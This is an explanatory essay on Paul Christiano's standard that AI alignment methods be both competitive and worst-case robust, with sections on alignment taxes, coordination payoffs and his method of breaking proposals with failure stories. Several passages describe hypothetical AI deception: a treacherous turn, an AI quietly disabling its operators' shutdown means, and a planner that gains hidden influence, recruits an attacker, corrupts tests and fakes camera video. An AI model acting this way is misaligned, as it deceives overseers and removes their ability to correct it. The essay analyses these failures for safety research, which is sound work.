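# Requiring AI alignment techniques to be both competitive and worst-case robust

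## What do "competitive" and "worst-case robust" mean?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems try to do what people want. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (Christiano, 2017) set an unusually strict standard for alignment methods, which should be both competitive and worst-case robust. A competitive method adds little cost, delay or loss of ability compared with the best AI that anyone could build without it. A worst-case robust method prevents catastrophic behaviour on every input, or in every plausible situation, including rare and hostile ones. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which still works to a version of this standard.

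Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but meeting both with one method is hard. A team can avoid building unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, as Christiano remarks, and a team that ignores safety adds no overhead. The difficulty depends on how one reads the two terms, and Christiano's own wording of them has changed over the years.

### What training leaves open

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run it on examples, score its outputs, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the values to improve the score. After enough rounds, the network does well on the examples and usually on similar ones.

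But the scores constrain the network only on inputs that developers have scored. Many settings of its numerical values fit the same examples, and they can produce different behavior on inputs that training never included, or included so rarely that mistakes on them barely changed the score. Deployment makes this worse, because a powerful system changes the world it works in, and developers cannot fully test it under those changed conditions beforehand. One special case is the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak or closely watched, then misbehaves once it can get away with it.

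Christiano illustrates the problem with a parable in which aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems and test them only by their answers. The humans answer faithfully for generations, perhaps because they believe they will die otherwise. The aliens cannot learn from these answers, however many they check, what the humans will do when they see a chance to escape.

Alignment here concerns what a system is trying to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that a bad employee was not a bad comparison for a misaligned AI. He also said that if AI systems want paperclips, people want human flourishing, and the systems are much more competent than people, the compromise between them may be nearly all paperclips. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three concepts of alignment in the machine-learning literature and argues that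 work promoting one can be counterproductive for another.

### Three requirements

In 2017 Christiano asked for methods that were secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary influences the environment, or when nature happens to behave like one. Christiano added that testing alone cannot establish security, which also requires argument and analysis. A competitive method yields an AI about as efficient and capable as the best one available by any means. It needs no extra engineering for each new domain and not much more data or computation, and it does not stop developers from using techniques that their rivals can use.

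A scalable method keeps working as the learning systems it relies on improve. This requirement rules out many methods. For example, a hand-written reward function that only roughly matches what people want may work for a weak system but fail once the system is clever enough to exploit the mismatch. Scalability also overlaps with competitiveness, since a method that breaks with each new generation of systems needs new research each time, which adds to its cost. This may be why Christiano's later statements of the goal tend to mention only the other two properties.

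### Competitiveness as a falling share

Christiano gave competitiveness a fairly exact test. Let *U* be the cost of building and running the best unaligned system of some generation, and let *A* be the extra cost of aligning it, research included. Alignment's share of the total is

*A* / (*U* + *A*)

and a strategy succeeds if this share falls towards zero as systems grow more powerful. *A* may grow without limit, provided that it grows more slowly than *U*. Christiano's word for this is "sublinear". If *U* stands in roughly for how powerful a system is, a few invented cost curves show what the test separates:

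| Extra cost of alignment (*A*) | Share at *U* = 100 | Share at *U* = 10,000 | Share at *U* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of *U* | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| One tenth of *U* | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Equal to *U* (total cost doubles) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99 times *U* (total cost is a hundredfold) | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Only the first curve passes the test. A fixed 10% overhead never passes, although it is much easier to accept than a doubling. Some methods pass even though their overhead would be ruinous for a long time. For example, if *A* were a thousand times the square root of *U*, alignment would take 99% of the total at the left of the table and half at the right. The test therefore describes only the long run, and a company deciding what to build this year needs an actual figure for the overhead.

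Christiano (2021) conceded in *My research methodology* that an argument on paper might show that the aligned version of a training problem is harder only by some bounded amount, but that only experiments can show whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times, a difference that matters a great deal. The comparison is always with what he calls an unaligned benchmark, the efficient but unsafe training method that a developer would otherwise use.

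### The alignment tax

The gap between an aligned system and its benchmark is usually called the alignment tax. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides it into lost performance, development effort and delay before deployment. Leike led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, and his figures come mostly from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions.

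Lost performance is what most people have in mind. Researchers often report it as a drop in benchmark scores, but Leike prefers to ask how much extra computation the aligned model needs, while in use, to win the lost performance back. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it does 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the work, a tax of 30%. (Leike's text gives 40%, which leaves out the single answer that those tasks would have needed anyway.)

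Performance taxes can also be negative. Human raters on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original had not been trained to be helpful. This is encouraging for competitiveness, but the comparison used typical requests, so it provides little evidence about how either model would behave in rare or hostile situations.

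Leike roughly guesses that aligning InstructGPT took between 5 and 20% of the effort of developing GPT-3. Most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. Fixed effort easily passes Christiano's test, since it becomes a vanishing share of the total as projects grow. But Leike also points out that the same techniques will at some point stop working on more capable models, and the effort will then no longer be fixed. Reusing code and data has also reduced delay. Getting from the raw model to a deployable one took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time Leike wrote.

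How large a tax is tolerable depends on the use. Leike thinks that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because its customers can easily switch suppliers. A much higher tax is tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research. If this work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) made a similar division earlier, between competing on performance, on cost, and on the date by which someone can build the system. In the comments, Christiano suggested combining the first two into a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", since a developer can usually buy performance with money. Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate between money and performance varies enormously with the situation. The measure also works best for small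 steps. A thousandfold overhead is hard to interpret, because nobody has a good picture of what spending a thousand times more on a technology would look like. The 2017 test was based on a trend, but another comment in the thread gives a specific level, an overhead of about 10%, as the goal for iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for training AI with the help of groups of AI assistants.

Dates are hard to convert in this way. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI improves so abruptly that the first project to reach a threshold gains control of events. A rival that takes 100 days longer to build its system loses, even if that system is twice as capable at half the price.

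### Average case and worst case

Ordinary machine learning aims at good results on average. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *D* for the distribution of inputs on which developers train and test, and *L*(*f*, *x*) for the size of the model's error. The average-case requirement is that the expected error be small:

E[*L*(*f*, *x*)] ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from *D*

For the worst case, let *H*(*f*, *x*) equal 1 if the model does something catastrophic on input *x*, and 0 if it does not. The requirement becomes

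*H*(*f*, *x*) = 0, for every *x* in *X*

where *X* contains every input the model could ever meet. *X* is wider than *D*, and a billion good answers no longer make up for one disaster.

Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in a million. A developer who tests it on a million random inputs has roughly a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If people then use the model a billion times, the expected number of failures is 1,000. Even this estimate assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in testing and that failures happen one at a time. In 2017, Christiano worried that because systems operate in the same world, a change in conditions that breaks one may break many at once.

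Engineers who run large websites often use a standard between average-case and worst-case performance, which a comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* calls quantile-case performance. They might measure the delay that all but the slowest 1% of requests stay under. This is sensible for a website, but the model in the example would pass such a test at 99.99% and still produce its thousand failures.

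Sampling a model's behaviour gives only average-case evidence, however many samples there are. One possible way to get beyond this is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it on them. Another is to make a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the model's behaviour deduced from its internal structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble the sampled ones.

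### Which failures count

Christiano's requirement was always narrower than good behaviour on every input, which no system can achieve. In 2018 he distinguished benign failures from malign ones, and the requirement is to avoid the malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a new situation it cannot handle and performs poorly or erratically, as when an AI that runs a power grid misjudges a freak storm. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended. The failure would be malign if the same AI detected that its operators had stopped reading the logs and quietly disabled their means of switching it off.

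The worst-case demand covers only malign failures. In 2017 Christiano was already asking that a system never respond to a bad input by "actively trying to hurt us", as long as people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. Benign failures can still kill people when the stakes are high, so a model that fully meets the demand may still be unsafe to put in charge of a power grid. Malign failures are worse in one respect, because they consistently push towards the AI's goals at the expense of what people value.

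These failures may also be easier to rule out. In replies under *My research methodology*, Christiano compares them to a program that, when it unpacks a malicious compressed file, starts sending the user's keystrokes to a stranger. Careful programmers should be able to prevent that whatever the facts about compression are. By contrast, Christiano's gut reaction to the idea of a bridge that never falls down, even in the worst case, is to ask why that would be possible. One reader objected that misalignment is the default result of strong optimisation, not a strange accident. Christiano partly agreed, saying that the malicious file also causes the bad outcome in some sense by default if there are no countermeasures, but the hope of ruling out such failures rests on how different they are from the intended behaviour.

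The line between innocent errors and working against a person's wishes is sometimes unclear. Suppose an AI predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible plans for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the error is innocent, but it directs a powerful search against the person's real wishes. Christiano acknowledged this problem and hoped that building systems to accept correction, instead of acting on a best guess about human preferences, would make the two kinds of failure more distinct.

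### From "secure" to "no plausible failure story"

The wording of the requirement changed twice. In 2017 the word was "secure", which referred to hostile environments. In 2018 the target became a trained model that never fails catastrophically, or more concretely, one that never gives an output its overseer would judge catastrophically bad. The overseer is the person, model or combination of both that judges a model's behaviour during training or use. The 2018 target is close to the condition on every *x* above, with the overseer supplying *H*.

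By 2021 Christiano was describing the danger as egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The goal was now a competitive training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story about how it produces such an AI. A failure story describes concretely what the network might learn and how that would cause harm. For example, a planner might learn to feed false pictures to the cameras its supervisors watch. A story about how the method ends up uncompetitive also disqualifies it.

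This version covers every plausible way that neural networks might learn and generalise, as well as inputs, and includes ways that nobody has yet observed. It is less strict in another respect, because it depends on how hard people have looked for failures. Christiano expected convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a story in which the technique goes wrong, rather than a literal proof of safety.

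A comment under the 2021 post set out five places where a researcher might stop worrying:

1. Naive: there is a story about how the method works.
2. Typical-case: after a hard search for ways it could fail, failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case: after the same search, no plausible failure comes to mind.
4. Ordinary paranoia: no logically and physically possible failure comes to mind.
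5. Security mindset: in addition, there is a written argument that the method will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the first step and the better ones at the second, and placed Christiano at the third. Christiano replied that the third and fourth hardly differ, since plausibility is a matter of degree and the most plausible remaining failure should become steadily less plausible as work continues. He saw the fifth as a later stopping point in the same process, and expected experiments to have taken over much of the work from theory by then. The 2017 text seems somewhat closer to the fifth step than the 2021 version, because it insists on an actual argument for why a method works.

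The commenter also asked what counts as a plausible failure story. A strict test would exclude many stories, so most methods would pass and the standard would fall towards the second step, while a loose test would raise it to the fourth. Christiano's answer to another reader leans towards a loose test, since he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it is not.

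## Why ask for both at once?

Either requirement is trivial to meet without the other, so neither gives researchers much to work on by itself. The research problem is to keep the unsafe model's abilities while removing the danger.

The two demands conflict even in fairly ordinary decisions. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physical argument no human can follow. Its overseers can approve the design or refuse because they do not understand it. Always refusing is fairly safe, but it permanently gives up whatever the AI could achieve for reasons beyond human understanding, and a rival who approves such designs will get those benefits. The overseers could keep the benefits by approving every design, but they would then have no protection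 against a harmful one.

Each requirement also makes the other more important. A perfectly safe method does no good if developers use something else. A highly competitive method may spread to most of the world's AI systems, and then a failure that happens once in a hundred million uses will happen often.

Researchers could still take the two demands in turn, first looking for a safe method regardless of the resources it uses and then making it more efficient. Failure at the first stage would give an early warning, because if nobody can find a safe method that uses a thousand times as much computation as the unsafe one, nobody is likely to find one that uses 1.1 times as much. But the first stage would need a minimum level of ability, since otherwise a spreadsheet would count as a safe method, and some limit on resources. Together, these requirements amount to a weak form of competitiveness.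 The first stage may also produce a method that can't be made efficient, such as one that is safe because people check every step by hand.

### Competitiveness as a guard against optimism

Christiano's first argument for competitiveness, in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, is that researchers can easily misjudge how much an uncompetitive method gives up. Suppose an alignment method forbids an AI to carry any memory from one task to the next. This is clearly uncompetitive in general, because a rival's AI can use memory, but it is much harder to say how uncompetitive. The rule might make almost no difference when translating documents and make the AI nearly useless for managing a year-long building project, and nobody knows which kind of work will matter most when powerful systems arrive. With so much uncertainty, a researcher can easily decide that the loss will probably be tolerable.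 Christiano would rather avoid the estimate and ask whether the method imposes any restriction of this kind.

He adds that a method should work across a very wide range of AI techniques, even those that may never become important. A method that works with every technique researchers can foresee is more likely to work with unforeseen ones.

The strict standard prevents one kind of error but makes another more common, because it rejects every method with an unknown tax, including some whose tax would have turned out to be 2%. The supposedly easy judgement that a method is plausibly competitive is also unreliable. Christiano later conceded that only experiments can separate a tiny overhead from a hundredfold one, so a method can seem competitive in theory and fail in practice. The argument therefore works better as advice on what to research than on what to deploy. A theorist choosing between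 ten half-formed ideas can drop the ones with obvious handicaps, but a developer with two finished, imperfect methods has to compare them.

### When does being careful stop paying?

The second argument is that anyone who alone adopts a method that makes their AI less competitive will be overtaken. Christiano expects that, by default, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or perhaps from people who would welcome unaligned AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". He had in mind more than arms races, because most resources, especially in space, still belong to nobody. A country ten years ahead in technology could end up with most of them without attacking anyone. If everyone's property were completely secure and nothing were left to claim, cautious people could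 opt out and develop AI as slowly as they liked.

The following example uses invented numbers. Two developers share a market, and each would earn 50 if neither took precautions and nothing went wrong. A careful developer pays an alignment tax, *t*. If its rival is careless, the careful developer also loses customers worth another *t* to the rival's better or cheaper product. Each careless developer creates a risk of disaster, with an expected cost of 10 to itself and 10 to the other developer.

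| What a developer earns | Tax of 2 | Tax of 12 | Tax of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival also careful | 48 | 38 | 25 |
| Careful, rival careless | 36 | 16 | −10 |
| Careless, rival careful | 42 | 52 | 65 |
| Careless, rival also careless | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At a tax of 2, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does. At a tax of 12, each does better by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up with 30, although each would get 38 if both were careful. At a tax of 25, even if both kept an agreement to be careful, they would be worse off than if both were careless.

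A developer earns more by being careful only if the tax, *t*, is below 5. If its rival is careful, it earns 50 − *t* by being careful and 50 + *t* − 10 by being careless, and these are equal when *t* = 5. If its rival is careless, it earns 40 − 2*t* by being careful and 30 by being careless, which are also equal when *t* = 5. But both developers earn more under an agreement to be careful than if both are careless until the tax reaches 20, where 50 − *t* falls to 30. They therefore need to coordinate when the tax is between 5 and 20, but not when it is below 5.

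Rivalry causes only part of this gap. If customers could not switch, the first threshold would rise from 5 to 10. It would still be below 20, because half the harm from a developer's carelessness falls on the other developer. In reality, much of the harm would fall on people who don't develop AI, so an agreement that suits the developers may be too lax for everyone else.

The result also depends heavily on what developers believe about the danger. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* notes that before a launch, the danger of being scooped by a faster rival stands out more than the benefit of precautions that may prove unnecessary. If the developers in the example put the expected loss from a disaster at 2 each instead of 10, being careful is no longer worthwhile at a tax of 1.

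In the interview, Christiano guessed that the problem might be about a third as large without competitive pressure. Some of it would remain because most people want nicer things next year, and many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. Even without rivals, this impatience would work against a method that made AI slower to build or less useful.

The example supports low taxes, but not quite Christiano's demand that the tax shrink towards zero as a share of the total, because any tax below 5 has the same effect on the developers' choice. Aiming lower makes sense mainly because nobody knows the real threshold, and because the developer who worries least about disaster will have the lowest one. The example also leaves out several incentives for care, such as legal liability, customers who prefer reliable products, and the chance to retaliate later against a rival who cheats. Each would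 raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

A more modest version of the argument is harder to dispute. Christiano expects society to be able and willing to bear some alignment tax, but a higher tax makes coordination harder. Rules on AI are already difficult to enforce within one country, and they are harder to enforce between countries because a country that handicaps its own industry risks being overtaken by a less prudent one. In the example, a tax of 18 makes an agreement worth only 2 to each developer, while a developer who cheats on it gains 26. If research cuts the tax to 8, the agreement is worth 12 and cheating gains 6. The developers still need an agreement, but it is much easier to reach and keep. This argument doesn't assume that coordination will fail, and it implies that reducing the tax helps well before the tax reaches zero.

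### Why plan for the worst case?

Christiano's case for worst-case robustness also begins with the danger of optimism. Because the future is hard to predict, researchers can easily conclude that a method might work out all right. This mistake is harder to make when they must argue why the method works, and he considers requiring such an argument a good general principle for research done long before anyone needs the results.

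An argument can also fail if one of its premises is false. Attackers have broken encryption devices whose mathematics was sound by measuring how much power the chips used, which the mathematics did not cover. Christiano's hope for AI likewise depends on people keeping physical control of it. Writing an argument down at least lets other people find and check such conditions.

Another reason is the speed of AI progress. Engineers normally make a technology safer by watching it fail and fixing the cause, which works when failures are survivable and arrive more slowly than people can respond. Christiano thought it quite likely that powerful AI would arrive during or after a period of accelerating progress, when those conditions might no longer hold. But fast progress is mainly a reason to prepare early, and if time is short, an imperfect method that is ready may be more useful than a perfect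 one that arrives too late. Malign failures are a stronger reason to require worst-case robustness, because if a model hides its intentions, engineers have nothing to fix until it acts, even if progress is slow.

The most literal reason is that real adversaries may attack these systems. People can tolerate insecure software while machines handle modest sums of money under close supervision, but not when machines are mainly responsible for enforcing the law. Christiano worried less about human attackers than about a future in which launching an attack takes only money, because the proceeds of successful attacks can fund more. He also pointed out that if machine learning is insecure and almost all software relies on it, writing any secure software will be hard.

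Average-case evidence is much less reassuring when a model faces adversaries. If the model fails on one input in a million, an ordinary user will probably never see the failure, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. Defending against attackers still requires less than full worst-case robustness, because the defence only has to cover inputs that they have the resources to find and use. The difference shrinks if the attacker is the model itself, as in a treacherous turn, because the model can wait for a rare input instead of searching for one.

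Worst-case analysis also appeals to theorists because they can work much faster with simple, extreme cases. To predict how well a method will do on average, a researcher would have to know which situations future systems will meet and how often, which nobody knows. A single counterexample is enough to reject a method in the worst case, and a researcher can sometimes find one on paper in an afternoon. This lets research continue before dangerous systems exist to experiment on. But the convenience of this approach is not evidence that its worst cases are realistic, and a counterexample may describe something that no real network would ever learn. Researchers also have to choose which parts of the situation to treat as hostile, because no system can do useful work if every part is.

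### Forecasts and working assumptions

Some of these arguments predict that things will go badly, while others assume it in order to set a useful problem. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* to separate such reasons because he thought people often confused them and had recently caught himself doing so. Mary Phuong, who discussed the text with him, reduced the matter to asking when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should focus on the cases where things go badly, however likely those are.

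The clearest reason to believe it is the presence of an opponent. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people looking for hidden tricks in the actions that an unaligned AI proposes. Only a tiny share of all possible actions may be both disastrous and hard to spot, but the share hardly matters, since the AI is looking for exactly those actions. For the same reason, blocking some but not all of the ways in which an unaligned AI could get through its training achieves little. (How many of the models that training might produce are unaligned in the first place is a separate matter, because the training procedure is not trying to hurt anyone.)

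A long list of small risks can also justify pessimism. Shlegeris does not think it very likely that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. This is a reason for some people to work through the list even though each item sounds far-fetched. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, contributed the more general point that people's plans tend to be too optimistic.

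Other reasons make no prediction at all. One concerns where effort does the most good. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the gap between alignment progress *a* and the difficulty of the problem *d*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

A little extra progress then raises *p* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). This rate is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises the chance about 25 times as much in the first case. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well should therefore prepare for a world that is worse than expected, but someone who expects disaster should prepare for one that is better than expected. This supports worst-case thinking only for optimists. The calculation also leaves out how many people already work on each kind of world, and whether good ideas are easier to find in some of them.

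The remaining reason is generality, which Shlegeris explains by comparison with cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately when an eavesdropper reads every message they exchange. The question is useful even if usually nobody is listening, because any scheme that works against a constant eavesdropper also works without one, but the reverse is not true. If no such scheme exists, the cryptographer learns that people need some other way to keep their messages from being read.

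Alignment researchers make similar assumptions. Shlegeris gives the example of relaxed adversarial training, a variant of adversarial training in which the search can return descriptions of dangerous situations instead of complete inputs. People who develop it assume they have no interpretability tools (tools for working out what a network is computing inside). They assume this because they want a method that does not rely on such tools, not because they think the tools will never exist.

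Shlegeris puts competitiveness in the same group. He writes that much of the motivation for competitive alignment methods does not come from a belief that the world will fail to coordinate usefully on AI. This fits Christiano's text, where he expects society to make some sacrifice for alignment and describes nature as an adversary to set a standard for solutions. The warnings about real attackers and a race to the bottom are forecasts, but asking for both properties at once is mostly a choice of which problem to work on. A method that works in hostile conditions with almost no loss of competitiveness would also work in a calmer, more cooperative world.

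The argument that coordination will happen is therefore stronger against some people than others. In a 2022 discussion with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture gave a race to the bottom as one of his reasons for pessimism about anyone solving alignment. Good evidence of coordination would count directly against that view, but it would not refute the combined standard, which, like cryptography, is designed for bad conditions whether or not they occur.

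If governments were certain to make every developer accept a 30% overhead, a researcher close to a safe method with that overhead should finish it rather than look for one with a 1% overhead. A general solution is worth more than a narrow one, but it is usually harder to find. The comparison with cryptography may make the search seem more likely to succeed than it is, because cryptographers did find their schemes.

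In 2017, Christiano saw no fundamental obstacle to meeting both requirements, but thought that if there was one, understanding it in detail would improve research and help people build institutions to cope with it. This corresponds to the cryptographer's second outcome, but researchers would have to find the obstacle, and years of failed attempts may produce neither a method nor a proof that none exists. Even a convincing argument that one kind of AI cannot be both safe and competitive might not persuade developers to hold back, since they could hope that another kind would do better.

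### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano's 2019 talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, describes two ways for society to get developers to use a safe method that puts them at a disadvantage (Christiano, 2020). People can become more willing and able to bear this disadvantage, called the alignment tax, or researchers can reduce it. The forum article *Alignment tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, developers lose nothing by aligning their systems. At the maximum tax, an aligned system loses all its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. According to the article, the real tax is probably somewhere in between, where both approaches can help.

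In the two-developer example, research can lower the tax, while policy can raise the threshold up to which careful behaviour is the better choice. If a regulator fines each careless developer 20, that threshold rises from 5 to 15, so both developers would do better to use a method with a tax of 12, which neither would have adopted alone. Research that cut the tax from 12 to 4 would have the same effect without a regulator. If research cut it only to 8, a fine of a little over 6 would be enough.

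Christiano describes two ways to reduce the alignment tax. Researchers can advance kinds of AI that are easier to align, perhaps systems whose beliefs people can read, until they perform as well as the alternatives. Or they can take the methods that developers already use and find aligned versions that perform about as well. The first approach requires researchers to improve their systems faster than the rest of the field improves the alternatives. With the second, they can work on whatever methods the field produces, but they can't choose how hard those methods are to align.

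Much of what people usually call AI policy concerns willingness to accept the disadvantages of safer systems. In a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the post in which Christiano shared the talk, alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that the talk's overview puts policy work in two categories. One helps people accept those disadvantages, and the other helps society handle the effects of AI even when the systems are aligned. Better coordination often helps with both. Shah's example was the debate over whether to publish GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. The debate gave researchers time to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and practice in agreeing on when not to release a model.

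Christiano concentrated on reducing the tax because he thought progress there was easier, not because he thought it mattered more. In the interview he said that the largest uncertainty about how AI would turn out was how hard the problem is, followed by how people behave, including how much they invest and whether they can reach agreements. He put both ahead of technical research done in advance, but said that increasing this research by 10% would be "incredibly cheap", while an equally large change in how people behave would be an epic project. He made that comparison when a major machine-learning conference had only a few papers aimed directly at alignment, and it becomes less favourable to research as the field grows and the easier ideas run out.

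## Which alignment proposals fail the combined test?

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes how he quickly discards bad proposals for aligning the methods that developers already use. He starts with an unaligned benchmark, proposes a safer alternative, and rejects the alternative if he can tell a story in which it turns out egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. By 2021 he had rejected three families of proposals this way: learning from human feedback, iterated amplification, and the simplest versions of imitative generalization.

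### Propose an algorithm, then break it

If Christiano can't think of a failure story for a family of algorithms, he first tries to show that the whole family fails. If he can't, he fills in the details of one algorithm, because a precise proposal is easier to attack. If he still can't find a failure story once the algorithm is fully specified, researchers should build it and test it in practice.

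More often, every candidate looks doomed. He then rereads the failure stories for hints about what a better algorithm would have to do. When he has no new ideas, he checks the stories for contradictions, and if he finds none, he tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He would also consider such an account a success.

The stories are usually short. Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, that he typically writes a few lines of code that a network might have learned to run. He describes a toy world in which that code does well in training and adds a guess about how training works, for example that it finds the simplest program that earns a given score. He cuts the story down to the simplest conditions that still lead to disaster, then looks for an algorithm that handles that one case.

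A failure story can be unlikely, but it must be consistent with itself and with everything Christiano knows about the real world. He checks this by adding detail. If a model deceives its supervisors, for example, he asks which files it changes and who gains access as a result. Some stories turn out to be inconsistent when he does this. He also rejects any story that only works if the model is too weak to use language or to understand roughly what people want, since nobody needs a solution for models like that.

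He sometimes rescues a proposal by adding an assumption about the world, but he has to state the assumption and explain why it excuses the failure. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence. He is much more wary of assumptions about the algorithm. For instance, if a researcher assumes that a trained agent will adopt whatever goal its developers reward, the rest of the design tends to leave most of the difficulty to that step. An assumption about the world can cover up less of the difficulty, because the researcher still has to solve everything else.

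### Human feedback and plans that only look good

The simplest of the three proposals is also Christiano's usual benchmark. An AI receives video from cameras and controls motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will record after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video has the highest predicted rating.

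This method is competitive, so a failure story has to show that it is unsafe. In Christiano's story, the prediction model represents the world more accurately than the raters do. Some plans it can evaluate would gain the AI influence in ways people can't see. With enough influence, the AI could control the cameras and show an invented scene, which can look better than any real future. The search therefore picks a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake the video.

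Christiano gives the example of an AI whose job is to design a computing cluster. The AI changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole the engineers wouldn't recognise, and sends a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the tests the engineers use to measure the cluster's performance.

None of this contradicts anything Christiano knows, so he rejects the method. He also thinks a failure like this is fairly likely eventually, although it could take a long time. He calls his later story about imitative generalization more exotic, and includes it partly to show how broadly he is willing to define a plausible failure.

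### Iterated amplification and knowledge nobody can check

Iterated amplification is meant to give the raters better judgement. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, hands these to AI assistants and combines their answers. Developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of this AI become the assistants for the next round, so that the group can take on harder questions each time. At every step, the person and assistants supervising the new AI's training are together at least as capable as the new AI. Debate between models and recursive reward modelling, which trains a series of reward functions with AI help, depend on similar divisions of work.

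Tracing the whole process backwards would break the hardest task the final AI can do into smaller and smaller tasks, down to ones that a person can do alone. Some hard tasks do divide this way. For example, anyone who can recognise a good answer can find one, given enough helpers to try all the possibilities.

But some simple questions can't be answered by breaking them into easier ones. An example from Christiano's interview with Filan is the height of the Eiffel Tower, which someone has to look up. Training builds a huge number of such facts into a network. In principle, a large team could also learn them by studying all the training data and drawing its own conclusions. But amplification requires the trained AI to be able to do each piece of the work, and an AI that has absorbed the tower's height may not know how to find it in an encyclopedia.

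A single number is easy to check. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a harder case, a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of observations of the planets, and it accurately predicts their positions many days ahead. They can easily confirm its accuracy, but they haven't learned a law of motion that they could examine or apply elsewhere.

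In Christiano's failure story for amplification, an AI trains on a large number of videos and learns a model of the world that predicts what cameras will record. The model also predicts events that no camera shows, such as which programs are running on a computer. These predictions are valuable and have no close substitute. But the AI assistants used in amplification can't retrace in small steps how the model was found, because finding it took far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question, and there were too many intermediate results to store in its network.

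Suppose, for example, that a company uses such a model to run a data centre. It has these options:

| What the company does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Refuses to plan with the model | A rival plans with a similar model and runs its data centre better and more cheaply |
| Lets the AI plan with the model | The AI may choose a plan in which unseen computers take over the cameras, and the assistants can't tell |
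| Has people and assistants rebuild the model's knowledge in steps they can follow | The work costs far more than training the original model |

The first and third options are uncompetitive, and the second is unsafe. The company could refuse to use the model, or pay to rebuild its knowledge, if competitiveness were not required. Without the worst-case requirement, it could cite the model's good record and go ahead. But that record shows average-case performance, which is weak evidence about plans that an AI has selected out of millions because they look good on camera.

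The damage therefore comes from combining the two demands, but its size depends on Christiano's unquantified assumption that no alternative is nearly as useful as the unchecked predictions. If ordinary monitoring gave the company 98% of the benefit, it would lose 2% by refusing to use the model, which many developers would accept. The story shows that amplification could be ruinously uncompetitive, but not how large the loss would be in practice.

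MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* had earlier complained about trade-offs of this sort. It reports that Christiano could often answer a single objection, but in a way that seemed to make other difficulties worse. The writer could not see any one concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked.

### When should a researcher give up on an algorithm?

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is convincing enough to stop defending one algorithm and look for another. People had described hard cases for amplification years earlier, such as translating between two languages when each helper knows only one of them. To Shah, the later story about unchecked knowledge seemed a clearer and more general version of the same objection, so he wanted to know what had changed.

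Christiano, who counts a story as plausible until someone refutes it, replied that he didn't think amplification had ever been free of failure stories. But his view of what a solution would look like had changed. Around 2016, he thought that the learning might take place inside the tree of questions and answers. Until mid-2017, he found it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed that it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He had also moved to applied work, which left less time for theory.

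Christiano added that there is no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it. One story is enough to show that an algorithm fails in its current form, but the researcher still has to judge whether to repair it. Christiano spent years on such repairs.

### Imitative generalization and alien concepts

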